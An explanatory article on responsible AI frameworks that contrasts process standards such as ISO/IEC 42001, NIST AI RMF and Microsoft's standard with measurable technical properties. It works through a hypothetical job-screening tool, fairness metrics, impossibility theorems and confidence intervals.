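# Responsible AI frameworks: process standards and technical properties of AI systems

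## Requirements on organisations and requirements on systems

Responsible AI refers to efforts to develop and use artificial intelligence so that it treats people fairly, protects their privacy and works reliably, and so that someone is answerable when it does harm. By 2021 companies, research institutions and public organisations had issued nearly a hundred sets of principles and guidelines for ethical AI, according to *AI and Ethics* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a chapter from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A *responsible AI framework* is a document, such as a standard, a government framework or a company policy, that sets out how an organisation should develop, deploy and oversee AI.

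Most requirements in these frameworks concern what an organisation does. It should carry out an *impact assessment*, a documented study of how an AI system may affect people and society. It should practise *stakeholder engagement*, the involvement of users, affected people and others with an interest in the system in decisions about it. It should also assign responsibility to named people, monitor the system after release and correct what goes wrong. A standard whose requirements are of this kind is a *process standard*. CSIRO's *RAI Standards*, an entry in the agency's catalogue of governance practices, presents standards for responsible AI as descriptions of "repeatable processes".

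A *technical property*, by contrast, is a measurable feature of a particular system, such as its error rates for different groups of people. Another example is *robustness*, which is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. Turning a property into a requirement also takes a *threshold*, the value a measurement must reach for the system to be acceptable. A *product standard* sets requirements for a particular system's properties, how to test them, or both. "Product" covers software and services as well as physical goods.

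### A tool that screens job applications

Suppose a company makes a tool that reads job applications and selects some for a recruiter to look at. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, lists hiring among the high-risk uses of AI, along with critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An employer runs the tool on 1,000 applications, and it selects 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 140 of the 400 in group B.

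The selection rate is therefore 300/600, or 50%, for group A and 140/400, or 35%, for group B. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, it is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. The impact ratio is only one of several measures of fairness, but it is easy to compute.

A process requirement might oblige the maker to assess the tool's impacts and consult applicants before release, while a property requirement might be that the tool's impact ratio is at least 0.8.

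The maker can fully satisfy the process requirement and still sell a tool that fails the ratio requirement. It writes the assessment, meets applicants from both groups, records their worry that the tool favours group A, along with its own reply, and releases the tool unchanged at 0.70. The process requirement does not oblige it to act on what applicants say. A rival might consult nobody, write nothing down, and sell a tool that selects 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 160 of the 400 in group B, perhaps without knowing its ratio. That ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, so the tool passes because it selects 20 more applicants from group B than the maker's tool does.

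The first maker could also pass by selecting fewer applicants from group A. If its tool selects only 262 from group A and still 140 from group B, the ratio rises to about 0.80, but nobody in group B is better off. Applicants might well have objected to this if someone had asked them. They might also have raised problems that the ratio doesn't measure, such as a tool that marks people down for a gap in employment or gives no reason for a rejection.

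The two requirements are logically independent, but a maker that consults applicants may still be more likely to produce a fair tool than one that does not. Whether it is, and by how much, is an empirical question.

### Quality management and product testing

The same division is much older than responsible AI. A *management system* consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records by which an organisation pursues an aim and corrects itself. The formal definition in ERA's *Management system*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, covers an organisation's structure, responsibilities and planning, but not the quality of what it produces. A *quality management system* is a management system meant to ensure that each product meets its requirements. The best-known standard for such systems is ISO 9001. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to ANSI's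 *ISO 9001:2026*, a notice from the American standards institute about the latest edition.

ISO 9001 sets requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products", as *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* puts it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the association of national accreditation bodies, issued this joint communiqué in July 2009, according to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*. The two bodies expect a certified organisation to provide conforming products consistently, but a certificate does not guarantee that every item conforms. It also does not imply that the product is superior or has itself been certified. The communiqué predates the current edition of ISO 9001, but ANSI notes that the new edition keeps the core framework.

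Product testing examines the product rather than the organisation. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object, usually in a laboratory, and inspection as regular checks of a product against set criteria, as with fire extinguishers. A factory can hold an ISO 9001 certificate while one of its extinguishers fails inspection, and the certificate might still be sound because it concerned how the factory works.

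*Conformity assessment* is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO defines *certification* as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO does not certify anyone. If the maker of the screening tool were certified, an accreditation body could check the certifier, the certifier would check the maker's management system, and the maker would check the tool, so only the maker would have to look at the selection rates.

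The European Union's (2024) regulation on standardisation defines a standard as a specification with which "compliance is not compulsory". A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission made such a request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023 for the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. If the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, whoever follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is called *presumption of conformity*.

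The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. It entered into force on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is slightly surprising that the first standard is about processes, because the Act is a law about products. According to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the Act focuses on individual systems and product safety, whereas ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, focuses on organisational practices. CEN-CENELEC say EN 18286 will give companies a clearer way to demonstrate conformity, especially with Article 17 of the Act, and expect further standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

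### Mixed requirements

Many rules fit neither category neatly. In a *mixed requirement*, the organisation must test a property but chooses the metric and threshold itself. ISO 9001 comes close to this pattern. In their communiqué, IAF and ISO expect a certified organisation to ensure that its product's characteristics are specified, and then to monitor and control them, but they don't prescribe any characteristics or values. Those come from customers and the law, and the organisation must set any value that neither supplies.

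Suppose the maker of the screening tool must "test for unfair differences between groups against documented acceptance criteria". Its 1,000 applications again result in 300 and 140 selections. The table shows whether these results would meet each of four possible criteria.

| Metric | Result for the tool | Threshold the maker sets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | At least 0.80 | Fails |
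| Impact ratio | 0.70 | At least 0.65 | Passes |
| Difference between selection rates | 15 percentage points | At most 20 points | Passes |
| Group B's share of applicants minus its share of those selected | 8.2 percentage points | At most 10 points | Passes |

A maker that picked any of the last three could run a real test, report the actual number and truthfully record that the tool passed. An auditor who checks only that the test took place and that the tool met the documented criteria would find nothing wrong.

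There is a reasonable case for letting an organisation choose the threshold its system must meet. A standard that covers every sector can hardly set one number for both a recruiter and a hospital, and the organisation usually knows more than the standard's drafters about what its system is for. But the organisation also has an interest in choosing a threshold that its system already meets. A rule can reduce this problem by requiring the organisation to set and justify its criteria before it sees the results, or by giving an outsider the power to reject them. Without such a provision, a mixed requirement ensures that the organisation measures its system but guarantees very little about the result.

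### The distinction in writing on innovation and AI

The terms "product" and "process" came to this field through research policy. In *Prospects for technology assessment in a framework of responsible research and innovation*, René von Schomberg, then an official in the European Commission's research directorate, proposed that responsible innovation has a "product dimension" and a "process dimension". Products should be ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable, criteria he drew from the EU's treaty and its charter of fundamental rights. The process should involve stakeholders early enough for innovators to respond to society's needs and for others to share responsibility for the outcome. He placed standards, certification and accreditation under process.

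However, von Schomberg's product dimension is not a list of technical properties. There is no test for "socially desirable", and the methods he recommends for achieving it, such as technology assessment and demonstration projects, are themselves procedures. He later called the two dimensions "naturally interrelated". To support this, von Schomberg (2013) described a Dutch system of electronic patient records in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*. The government abandoned the system in 2011, after 15 years and 300 million euros, because the senate rejected it over unresolved privacy issues. He argued that earlier engagement would have made the project more successful. That is plausible, but one failed project without a comparison cannot establish it.

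Von Schomberg is more persuasive on thresholds. Discussing security technologies such as body scanners, he argued that the baseline for an acceptable risk or an acceptable intrusion on privacy is "essentially political", so the public should debate it and legal experts alone should not settle it. The argument also applies to mixed requirements, where a private company often sets the baseline on its own.

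Zhu and colleagues brought the distinction to AI. They thought earlier work had focused too narrowly on turning ethical principles into mathematical guarantees about products, and had neglected what development processes could add. Their table sorts measures for each of Australia's eight AI ethics principles under "Product" and "Process and People". For fairness, the product column includes an explicit definition of fairness, fairness-aware data and algorithms, and continuous monitoring. The other column includes organisational boards, licensed developers, and procedures for trading fairness off against accuracy and profit. The product column covers more than technical properties as defined above, because it includes design features and documents as well as measurable properties.

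They advise relying on product measures for principles that people can define and quantify, and on process measures for the rest. For the screening tool, that would mean measuring selection rates and using consultation for something like respect for applicants' autonomy. The advice works less well where a principle can be quantified in several conflicting ways, because somebody must then choose among the measures. The table partly reflects this limitation by listing a process for trade-offs among conflicting fairness measures.

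Zhu and colleagues also applied their scheme retrospectively to one of their own projects, which predicted crop yields from farmers' data. The team had analysed the model for hidden variables that might stand in for sensitive ones, and as a process safeguard two members had built fairness-aware models in parallel. Wellbeing had remained a high-level goal with no metric. The exercise illustrates the scheme's two columns but includes no comparison with a project that used neither. Zhu and colleagues caution that no measure can guarantee a good outcome on its own.

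A more recent survey, *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (Gadekallu, Dev and colleagues, 2025), separates organisation-level standards, which cover the procedures and practices a business puts in place, from product-level standards, which cover the development, testing and certification of individual AI systems. The definitions are clear, but the survey's lists do not follow them consistently. The product-level list includes a guideline on privacy impact assessments and two standards for *management systems*, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy. The organisation-level list includes a standard on programming interfaces for large pre-trained models. A reader who went by the "product" label could mistake a certificate for good security management for a test result on a particular system. It is safer to check what each requirement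 obliges someone to do or measure than to rely on the heading under which a standard appears.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether procedures produce better systems. The texts of standards and laws can establish what a maker must do and whether a rule specifies a threshold. Mathematical proofs about measures such as the impact ratio can establish which properties a tool can have at the same time. Studying audit practice can show whether a certifier runs the tool or only reads the maker's files.

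Effects are harder to establish. Other industries have used management standards for longer, so researchers there can compare whether certified firms went on to have fewer injuries or less pollution than similar uncertified firms, although a factory is an imperfect guide to a software company. Experiments can test whether a checklist or software tool changes what developers do by giving it to only some of them. Evidence about practitioners' daily work and the obstacles they face comes mainly from surveys and interviews, which are limited because people are describing their own conduct. Researchers can also measure selection rates in tools that employers have already bought, regardless of the maker's paperwork. Enforcement cases show whether regulators and courts in practice penalise the missing assessment, the ratio of 0.70, or neither.

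## What the frameworks tell organisations to do

ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the AI management system standard, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the full text unchanged. CEN approved the same text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard in March 2026, but approval alone does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

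An organisation that claims conformity must meet clauses 4 to 10, where the word "shall" marks each requirement. The table summarises the clauses and gives an example of what the maker of the screening tool might do under each.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, the issues that affect it, whose requirements it will address and what the management system covers | Limit the management system to its recruitment-software department |
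| 5. Leadership | Have top management set an AI policy and assign responsibility for conformity and reporting | Name a head of AI governance who reports to the chief executive |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, and define how it will assess risks, treat them and assess impacts | Decide how much risk of unfair rejection is acceptable |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and control its records | Train its engineers and keep evidence of the training |
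| 8. Operation | Carry out risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and around significant changes, and keep the results | Reassess the tool before replacing its model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Decide what to measure, audit its own management system and have top management review it | Report selection rates and audit findings to the board |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet requirements and consider how to remove their causes | Investigate a recruiter's complaint about the tool |

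According to AIQI, a single department can count as the organisation, so customers need to check which part of a company a certificate covers.

The standard sets almost no numerical requirements. It requires risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", which the organisation chooses. It sets no maximum interval, although a certifier that returns every year, as the National Standards Authority of Ireland typically does, may expect more than an occasional review. The organisation also writes the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and its objectives need only be "measurable (if practicable)".

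This discretion affects what the organisation must do when something goes wrong. Suppose a recruiter complains that the screening tool selects too few applicants from group B, and the maker confirms an impact ratio of 0.70. If the maker's own criteria require at least 0.80, it has a *nonconformity*, a failure to fulfil a requirement. Clause 10 then requires it to deal with the consequences, determine the cause, look for similar failures elsewhere, take any action needed, check that the action worked and keep a record. But if its criteria permit a ratio as low as 0.65, and no law, contract or accepted expectation requires more, there is no nonconformity and clause 10 does not require it to act.

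### Controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 *controls*, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. They cover nine areas: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use of the system, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most controls require the organisation to define, document or assess something. For example, it must set up a process for reporting concerns, give outsiders a way to report adverse impacts, and keep event logs at least while the system is in use, deciding when else to keep them. One control comes closer to requiring a technical property, because the organisation must ensure that its data meet quality requirements, though it sets those requirements itself.

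An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first decides how to treat the risks it has found and which controls it needs to do so. It then checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it has not left out anything necessary, and adds its own controls if the annex is not enough. It records the necessary controls in a *statement of applicability* and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can exclude a control, for example, if the risk assessment found it unnecessary and no external rule requires it. Finally, designated managers approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risks.

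The maker of the screening tool could exclude the control on suppliers if it builds everything itself. Excluding the four controls on impact assessment would achieve little, because clauses 6 and 8 require an impact assessment anyway.

The control on testing requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate the system, with criteria for using those measures. Annex B gives guidance on each control. For testing, it recommends that the organisation evaluate the system against documented criteria, which may include acceptable error rates. If the system cannot meet the criteria, the organisation should "reconsider or manage the deficiencies", which allows responses other than withholding the system. The organisation does not have to justify in its statement of applicability its decision to follow this guidance or not.

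Annex B's example of a threshold is a value for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For the screening tool, *precision* (P) is the share of selected applicants who are suitable, and *recall* (R) is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool selects. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose 500 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, including 330 of the 440 whom the tool selects. Then P = 330/440 = 0.75, R = 330/500 = 0.66, and F1 is about 0.70.

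Under the guidance, an organisation can choose F1 as the appropriate metric and then set the value it expects. The tool would pass at 0.65 and fail at 0.75. Neither result would show the gap between groups A and B, because F1 pools all the applicants. The guidance does suggest that organisations should consider acceptable values in light of, for example, experts' recommendations and what interested parties expect compared with existing practice without AI. For the maker, that could mean comparing the tool with human recruiters.

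### How to assess impacts

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. It can share the result with interested parties where appropriate, but it decides who those parties are and has no duty to publish.

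ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on how to carry out these assessments. The final draft of January 2025 says what organisations "should" do, although the law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* describes the same steps as "key requirements" that organisations "must" meet. ISO/IEC 42001 defines an impact assessment as a process by which impacts are "identified, evaluated and addressed", whereas under the definition in the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 the organisation only has to have "considered" them.

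The draft is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about when to reassess a system. An organisation should consider a new assessment when there is a change in the system's intended use, users, data or performance, in the law, or in the places and sectors where it operates. It should complete the reassessment before making the change. For instance, the maker of the screening tool should consider reassessing it before selling it in another country.

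An organisation may assess only its "high-risk" systems, but it should then document what makes a system high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It can use a shorter assessment to sort its systems. It should also assign responsibilities, which can include setting the scope, providing resources, arranging approval and liaising with contributors such as engineers, lawyers and labour representatives.

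ISO/IEC 42005 also covers "thresholds", which identify *sensitive uses*, those that could have a significant adverse impact on people, and *restricted uses*, those constrained by laws, policies or contracts. According to CMS, organisations should base these thresholds on the law, stakeholders' expectations, ethical frameworks and the state of the art, and should document what happens when a use crosses one, such as escalation or further review. Approval procedures should specify who signs off and when someone outside the organisation must validate the assessment. A hiring tool would probably count as a sensitive use and so receive more scrutiny, but the guidance does not limit its error rate or set an acceptable impact ratio.

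### Characteristics and functions in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. The framework lists the desired properties of systems separately from the work of organisations. Its first part describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

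The second part sets out four functions. *Govern* covers policies, roles and culture. Under *Map*, an organisation establishes a system's context and identifies its risks. It then analyses and tracks those risks under *Measure*, and prioritises and acts on them under *Manage*. Each function has specific outcomes. One outcome under Govern is that the organisation has procedures for deciding how much risk management it needs, "based on the organization's risk tolerance". A NIST comparison table matches this outcome to clause 6.1 of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers risk criteria, assessment and treatment.

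The two parts connect mainly in Measure, which covers the characteristics almost one by one. For fairness, an organisation evaluates the issues it identified under Map and documents the results. It then decides under Manage whether development or deployment should go ahead. The maker of the screening tool would identify unequal selection as a risk, measure the selection rates of 50% and 35%, record the difference and decide whether to release the tool. The list of characteristics makes organisations less likely to overlook a property, but NIST does not prescribe which fairness metric to use or how large a difference is acceptable.

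The framework is under revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The effect on the fairness characteristic is unclear. NIST has also drafted a separate testing method, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft, which was open for comment until 6 October 2026, describes four stages for building evaluations around an organisation's own objectives instead of relying on a uniform test. The method may lead to better measurements, but the organisation would still decide what to measure.

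### From values to system requirements

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets out a design procedure for turning values such as fairness into something engineers can build and test. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Under the standard, designers explore how the product will operate, consult stakeholders and decide which ethical values should take priority. They turn those values into ethical requirements, and then into technical controls and measures against risk. They also keep records so that others can trace each requirement through the design.

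The maker of the screening tool might start from the value of equal treatment. It could derive the requirement that a career break must not lower an applicant's score, and implement it by removing employment gaps from the model's inputs. It could then test the tool on pairs of applications that differ only in such a gap. A reviewer could trace the steps from the value to the test and see if any were missing.

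Soler Garrido and colleagues praised the standard for having more "product orientation" than the other international standards they had reviewed. It is still a process standard, but its procedure has to produce requirements for a particular product. They thought an assessor could easily verify compliance because the standard specifies the necessary evidence in detail.

They also found two important gaps. The standard mainly covers concept and development, so it would need additions for deployment and monitoring. It also lets its users choose which values to follow, as long as they give priority to legal requirements. A company could presumably rank speed of hiring above equal treatment and still follow the procedure correctly, if it stayed within the law. Anyone allowed to read the traceable record would at least be able to see that ranking.

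### Microsoft's internal standard

A company that writes a standard for its own teams can be more specific. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, which the company made public in 2022 and describes as a living document, has 17 goals. Goal A1 is a process requirement with set times, so an outsider with access to the files could check compliance from the dates. A team must complete an impact assessment early in development, typically when it defines the product vision. It must review the assessment with designated reviewers and get their approval "before development starts". It must then update and review the assessment "at least annually", when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

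The goals on fairness and reliability are mixed requirements. Goal F2 applies to systems that affect how resources or opportunities are allocated in areas such as employment, finance and housing. The team must set a target for the maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive them. Microsoft's standard therefore specifies what to measure, which ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework leave open, but it lets the team choose the target value.

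Goal RS1, on reliability, similarly requires the team to document acceptable error rates and the range of conditions in which they should hold, and then to test the system against them. For speech recognition, one such condition might be background noise. This is in effect a robustness requirement, but the team sets both the conditions and the acceptable error rates.

Goal F3 covers outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people. The team has to plan and carry out an evaluation and then reassess the design, but the goal does not require a numerical target. Microsoft acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than those for reducing unequal service or allocation.

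### The screening tool from first idea to retirement

Suppose the maker of the screening tool adopts Microsoft's standard. At the idea stage, it completes the impact assessment, explains how the tool will solve recruiters' problem and identifies the people who will oversee it. It lists demographic groups that may be at risk, including groups that combine several characteristics, such as older women. It checks whether hiring counts as a sensitive or restricted use under its rules. A sensitive use goes to a central office, which can add requirements. Coding starts only after the reviewers approve the assessment.

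During development, the team checks whether its data sets include the groups it has identified and collects more data for any that are missing. It also documents how well each model input measures what it is meant to measure. Years of unbroken employment, for instance, may be a poor measure of competence. The team then sets its release criteria, which might include a maximum difference of 10 percentage points between the groups' selection rates.

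In the first test, the tool selects 50% of group A and 35% of group B. The 15-point difference exceeds the target, so the team must reassess the design, including the training data and features, to reduce the gap. Suppose a new version still selects 300 of the 600 applicants in group A but now selects 160 of the 400 in group B. The rates are then 50% and 40%, and the 10-point difference just meets the target.

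If the new version had selected only 152 from group B, the difference would have been 12 points. The team would then have had to document any factors that justified the remaining difference, and publish the difference and those factors for customers. Goal F2 does not expressly prohibit release at that point. The company's reviewers and its central office would decide, so how strict the standard is depends heavily on them.

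After release, the team monitors the tool, gives customers and the public ways to report problems, and repeats the fairness test on a schedule it has set. It needs a plan for rolling the tool back, with an estimate of how long that would take. If the difference later rises to 14 points, the team must consult the reviewers and carry out a plan to close the gap. If a customer also wants to use the tool for promotions, the team must evaluate and document the new use or list it as unsupported.

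If evidence shows that the tool is not fit for its purpose, the maker can withdraw the intended use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the tool. However, Microsoft's standard has no goal for retiring a product that is simply obsolete. NIST's framework covers this with an outcome under Govern on decommissioning systems safely. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions decommissioning in a control that requires organisations to document the staff and skills used at each stage of a system's life.

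### Frameworks triggered by a model's capabilities

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also written safety frameworks in which a model's measured capabilities determine the procedures that apply to it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined "High" and "Critical" levels of capability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before deployment, a model that reached High needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reached Critical also needed them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework began with the same basic design.

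Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation works through its procedures and may then set a threshold. OpenAI's framework set thresholds first, so a test result could create a new duty. These thresholds were descriptions rather than scores, so someone had to judge whether the test results met them. In biology, for example, High meant roughly that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. An internal group reviewed the evidence, and the company's leadership made the decision.

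OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These frameworks deal with severe, large-scale harm, so the screening tool's impact ratio of 0.70 would not trigger any of their requirements.

The final table compares the texts, although reading them cannot establish whether anyone follows them.

| Framework | Required or recommended of the organisation | Required or recommended of the system | Who sets the threshold |
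|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system, risk and impact assessments, and justified controls | To meet criteria that the organisation documents | The organisation, within the law and its contracts |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on when and how to assess impacts, and who approves the result | No measured property | The organisation, for deciding which uses need escalation |
| NIST AI RMF | Voluntary outcomes under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage | Seven characteristics, without required values | The organisation |
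| IEEE 7000 | A traceable design procedure from values to controls | The requirements that the procedure produces | The designers, with priority for legal requirements |
| Microsoft's standard | Impact assessment before development and at least annually, with testing and monitoring | To be tested against targets for group differences and error rates | The product team, subject to internal review |
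| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Capability tests, and safeguards that depend on the results | Sufficiently low risk of severe harm, given its capabilities | The company |

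## How fairness and robustness are defined and measured

An organisation that may choose its own fairness metric has several options. The screening tool treats groups A and B identically by some common definitions of fairness and favours group A by others.

The comparison depends on who is qualified for the job. Suppose 300 of the 600 applicants in group A are qualified, and 140 of the 400 in group B. (These figures replace the ones in the F1 example.) The tool again selects 300 people from group A, 210 of them qualified, and 140 from group B, 98 of them qualified.

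| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 210 | 98 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 90 | 42 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 90 | 42 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 210 | 218 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

### Definitions of fairness

Let S = 1 mean that the tool selects an applicant and S = 0 that it rejects them. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant is qualified and Y = 0 that they are not. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave formal versions of several definitions of fairness, including these:

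- *Selection-rate parity*: the tool selects the same share of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.
- *Equal error rates*: both groups have the same *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects, and the same *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of qualified applicants whom it rejects.
- *Equal precision*: the same share of selected applicants is qualified in each group. Another name for precision is *positive predictive value* (PPV).

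| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(S = 1) | 300/600 = 50% | 140/400 = 35% |
| Precision | P(Y = 1 given S = 1) | 210/300 = 70% | 98/140 = 70% |
| False negative rate | P(S = 0 given Y = 1) | 90/300 = 30% | 42/140 = 30% |
| False positive rate | P(S = 1 given Y = 0) | 90/300 = 30% | 42/260 ≈ 16% |

Selected applicants are equally likely to be qualified in either group, and a qualified applicant has a 70% chance of selection in either group. But the impact ratio is 0.70, and an unqualified applicant from group A is almost twice as likely to be selected as one from group B. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 79% for group B and 70% for group A. The F1 score is 0.70 in both groups, so a maker that reported F1 separately for each group would find no gap.

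These are not the only candidates. Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count at least six kinds of fairness.

### Why the definitions conflict

The mixed results follow from the arithmetic. Let N be the number of people in a group and p the share of them who are qualified, known as the *base rate*. The group then has pN qualified applicants, of whom the tool selects TP = pN(1 − FNR). Precision is TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing FP by the number of unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

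FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.50/0.50 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.70 = 0.30 for group A and 0.35/0.65 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 0.16 for group B. Only the base rate differs between the two calculations, so when base rates differ, a tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates must have unequal false positive rates. The exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified applicant, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

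The impact ratio can be derived in the same way. A group's selection rate is (TP + FP)/N, which equals p(1 − FNR)/PPV. If precision and the false negative rate are the same in both groups, they cancel, and the impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. The maker cannot reach 0.80 with these applicants unless it gives up equal precision or equal false negative rates.

To equalize false positive rates, it could select 36 more unqualified applicants from group B, which would raise the impact ratio to 0.88 but cut precision in that group to 56%. Or it could find a version that wrongly selects 42 fewer people from group A, which would raise precision in group A to 81% and the impact ratio to 0.81, again without benefiting group B.

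Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the Florida data ProPublica released, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The identity implies that if precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, these reoffending rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

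The two cases differ in whom an error harms. A false positive from COMPAS can contribute to a harsher sentence, whereas a false positive from the screening tool gives someone an interview they would not otherwise have had. False negatives matter more to job applicants, and the tool treats the groups equally on those. Context can therefore make some measures more relevant than others, though it rarely narrows the choice to one. Chouldechova thought that selection-rate parity suited employment but was hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

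### The theorem for scores

Many tools give each person a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such scores:

- *Calibration within groups*: in each group, a share v of the people with score v are qualified. If 0.70 is the score, 70% of the people who receive it should be qualified, whichever group they belong to.
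- *Balance for the positive class*: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class*: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a method can satisfy all three only if it is possible to predict perfectly who is qualified, or if the groups have equal base rates.

Let p be the share of people in a group who are qualified, x their average score, and y the average score of the unqualified people. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of qualified members, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, calibration and balance can both hold only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

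The screening tool's scores would be calibrated if everyone selected received 0.70, rejected applicants in group A received 0.30 (90 of the 300 are qualified), and rejected applicants in group B received about 0.16 (42 of 260). Qualified applicants would then average 0.58 in group A and 0.54 in group B, and unqualified applicants would average 0.42 and 0.25. Both balance conditions would fail despite the calibration, because the averages differ between the groups.

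The exceptions offer little practical help. Perfect prediction is unrealistic in hiring. When base rates are equal, all three conditions can be met, but one way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which is useless to a recruiter. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can approximately satisfy all three conditions only when the data are close to one of the exceptions.

The theorem applies to human judgement as well as to software, so replacing the tool with recruiters would not avoid the conflict. The conflict can be small, however. If the base rates were 50% and 48%, and precision and false negative rates stayed equal, the false positive rates would be 30% and about 28%, a gap that many people would tolerate.

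### Sampling error

All these figures come from 1,000 applications, and another 1,000 would give slightly different ones. If the applicants are a random sample of those the tool will meet, a confidence interval indicates how uncertain the impact ratio is. The usual method works with the ratio's natural logarithm, whose standard error is

√[(1 − a)/(a × n₁) + (1 − b)/(b × n₂)]

where a and b are the selection rates of groups A and B, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. Here it is √(0.50/300 + 0.65/140), or about 0.079. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.079) gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.82.

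This interval includes 0.80, the level of the "four-fifths rule" that comes up in audits of hiring tools in New York. The rival tool that selected 160 people from group B has a ratio of exactly 0.80, with an interval of about 0.69 to 0.92. A requirement of "at least 0.80" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how to treat the interval. If the requirement applies to the measured ratio, the maker's tool fails and the rival passes. If a tool fails only when its whole interval is below 0.80, both pass. If the whole interval must be at or above 0.80, both fail. To pass under that last rule, a tool would have to select at least 183 of the 400 applicants in group B.

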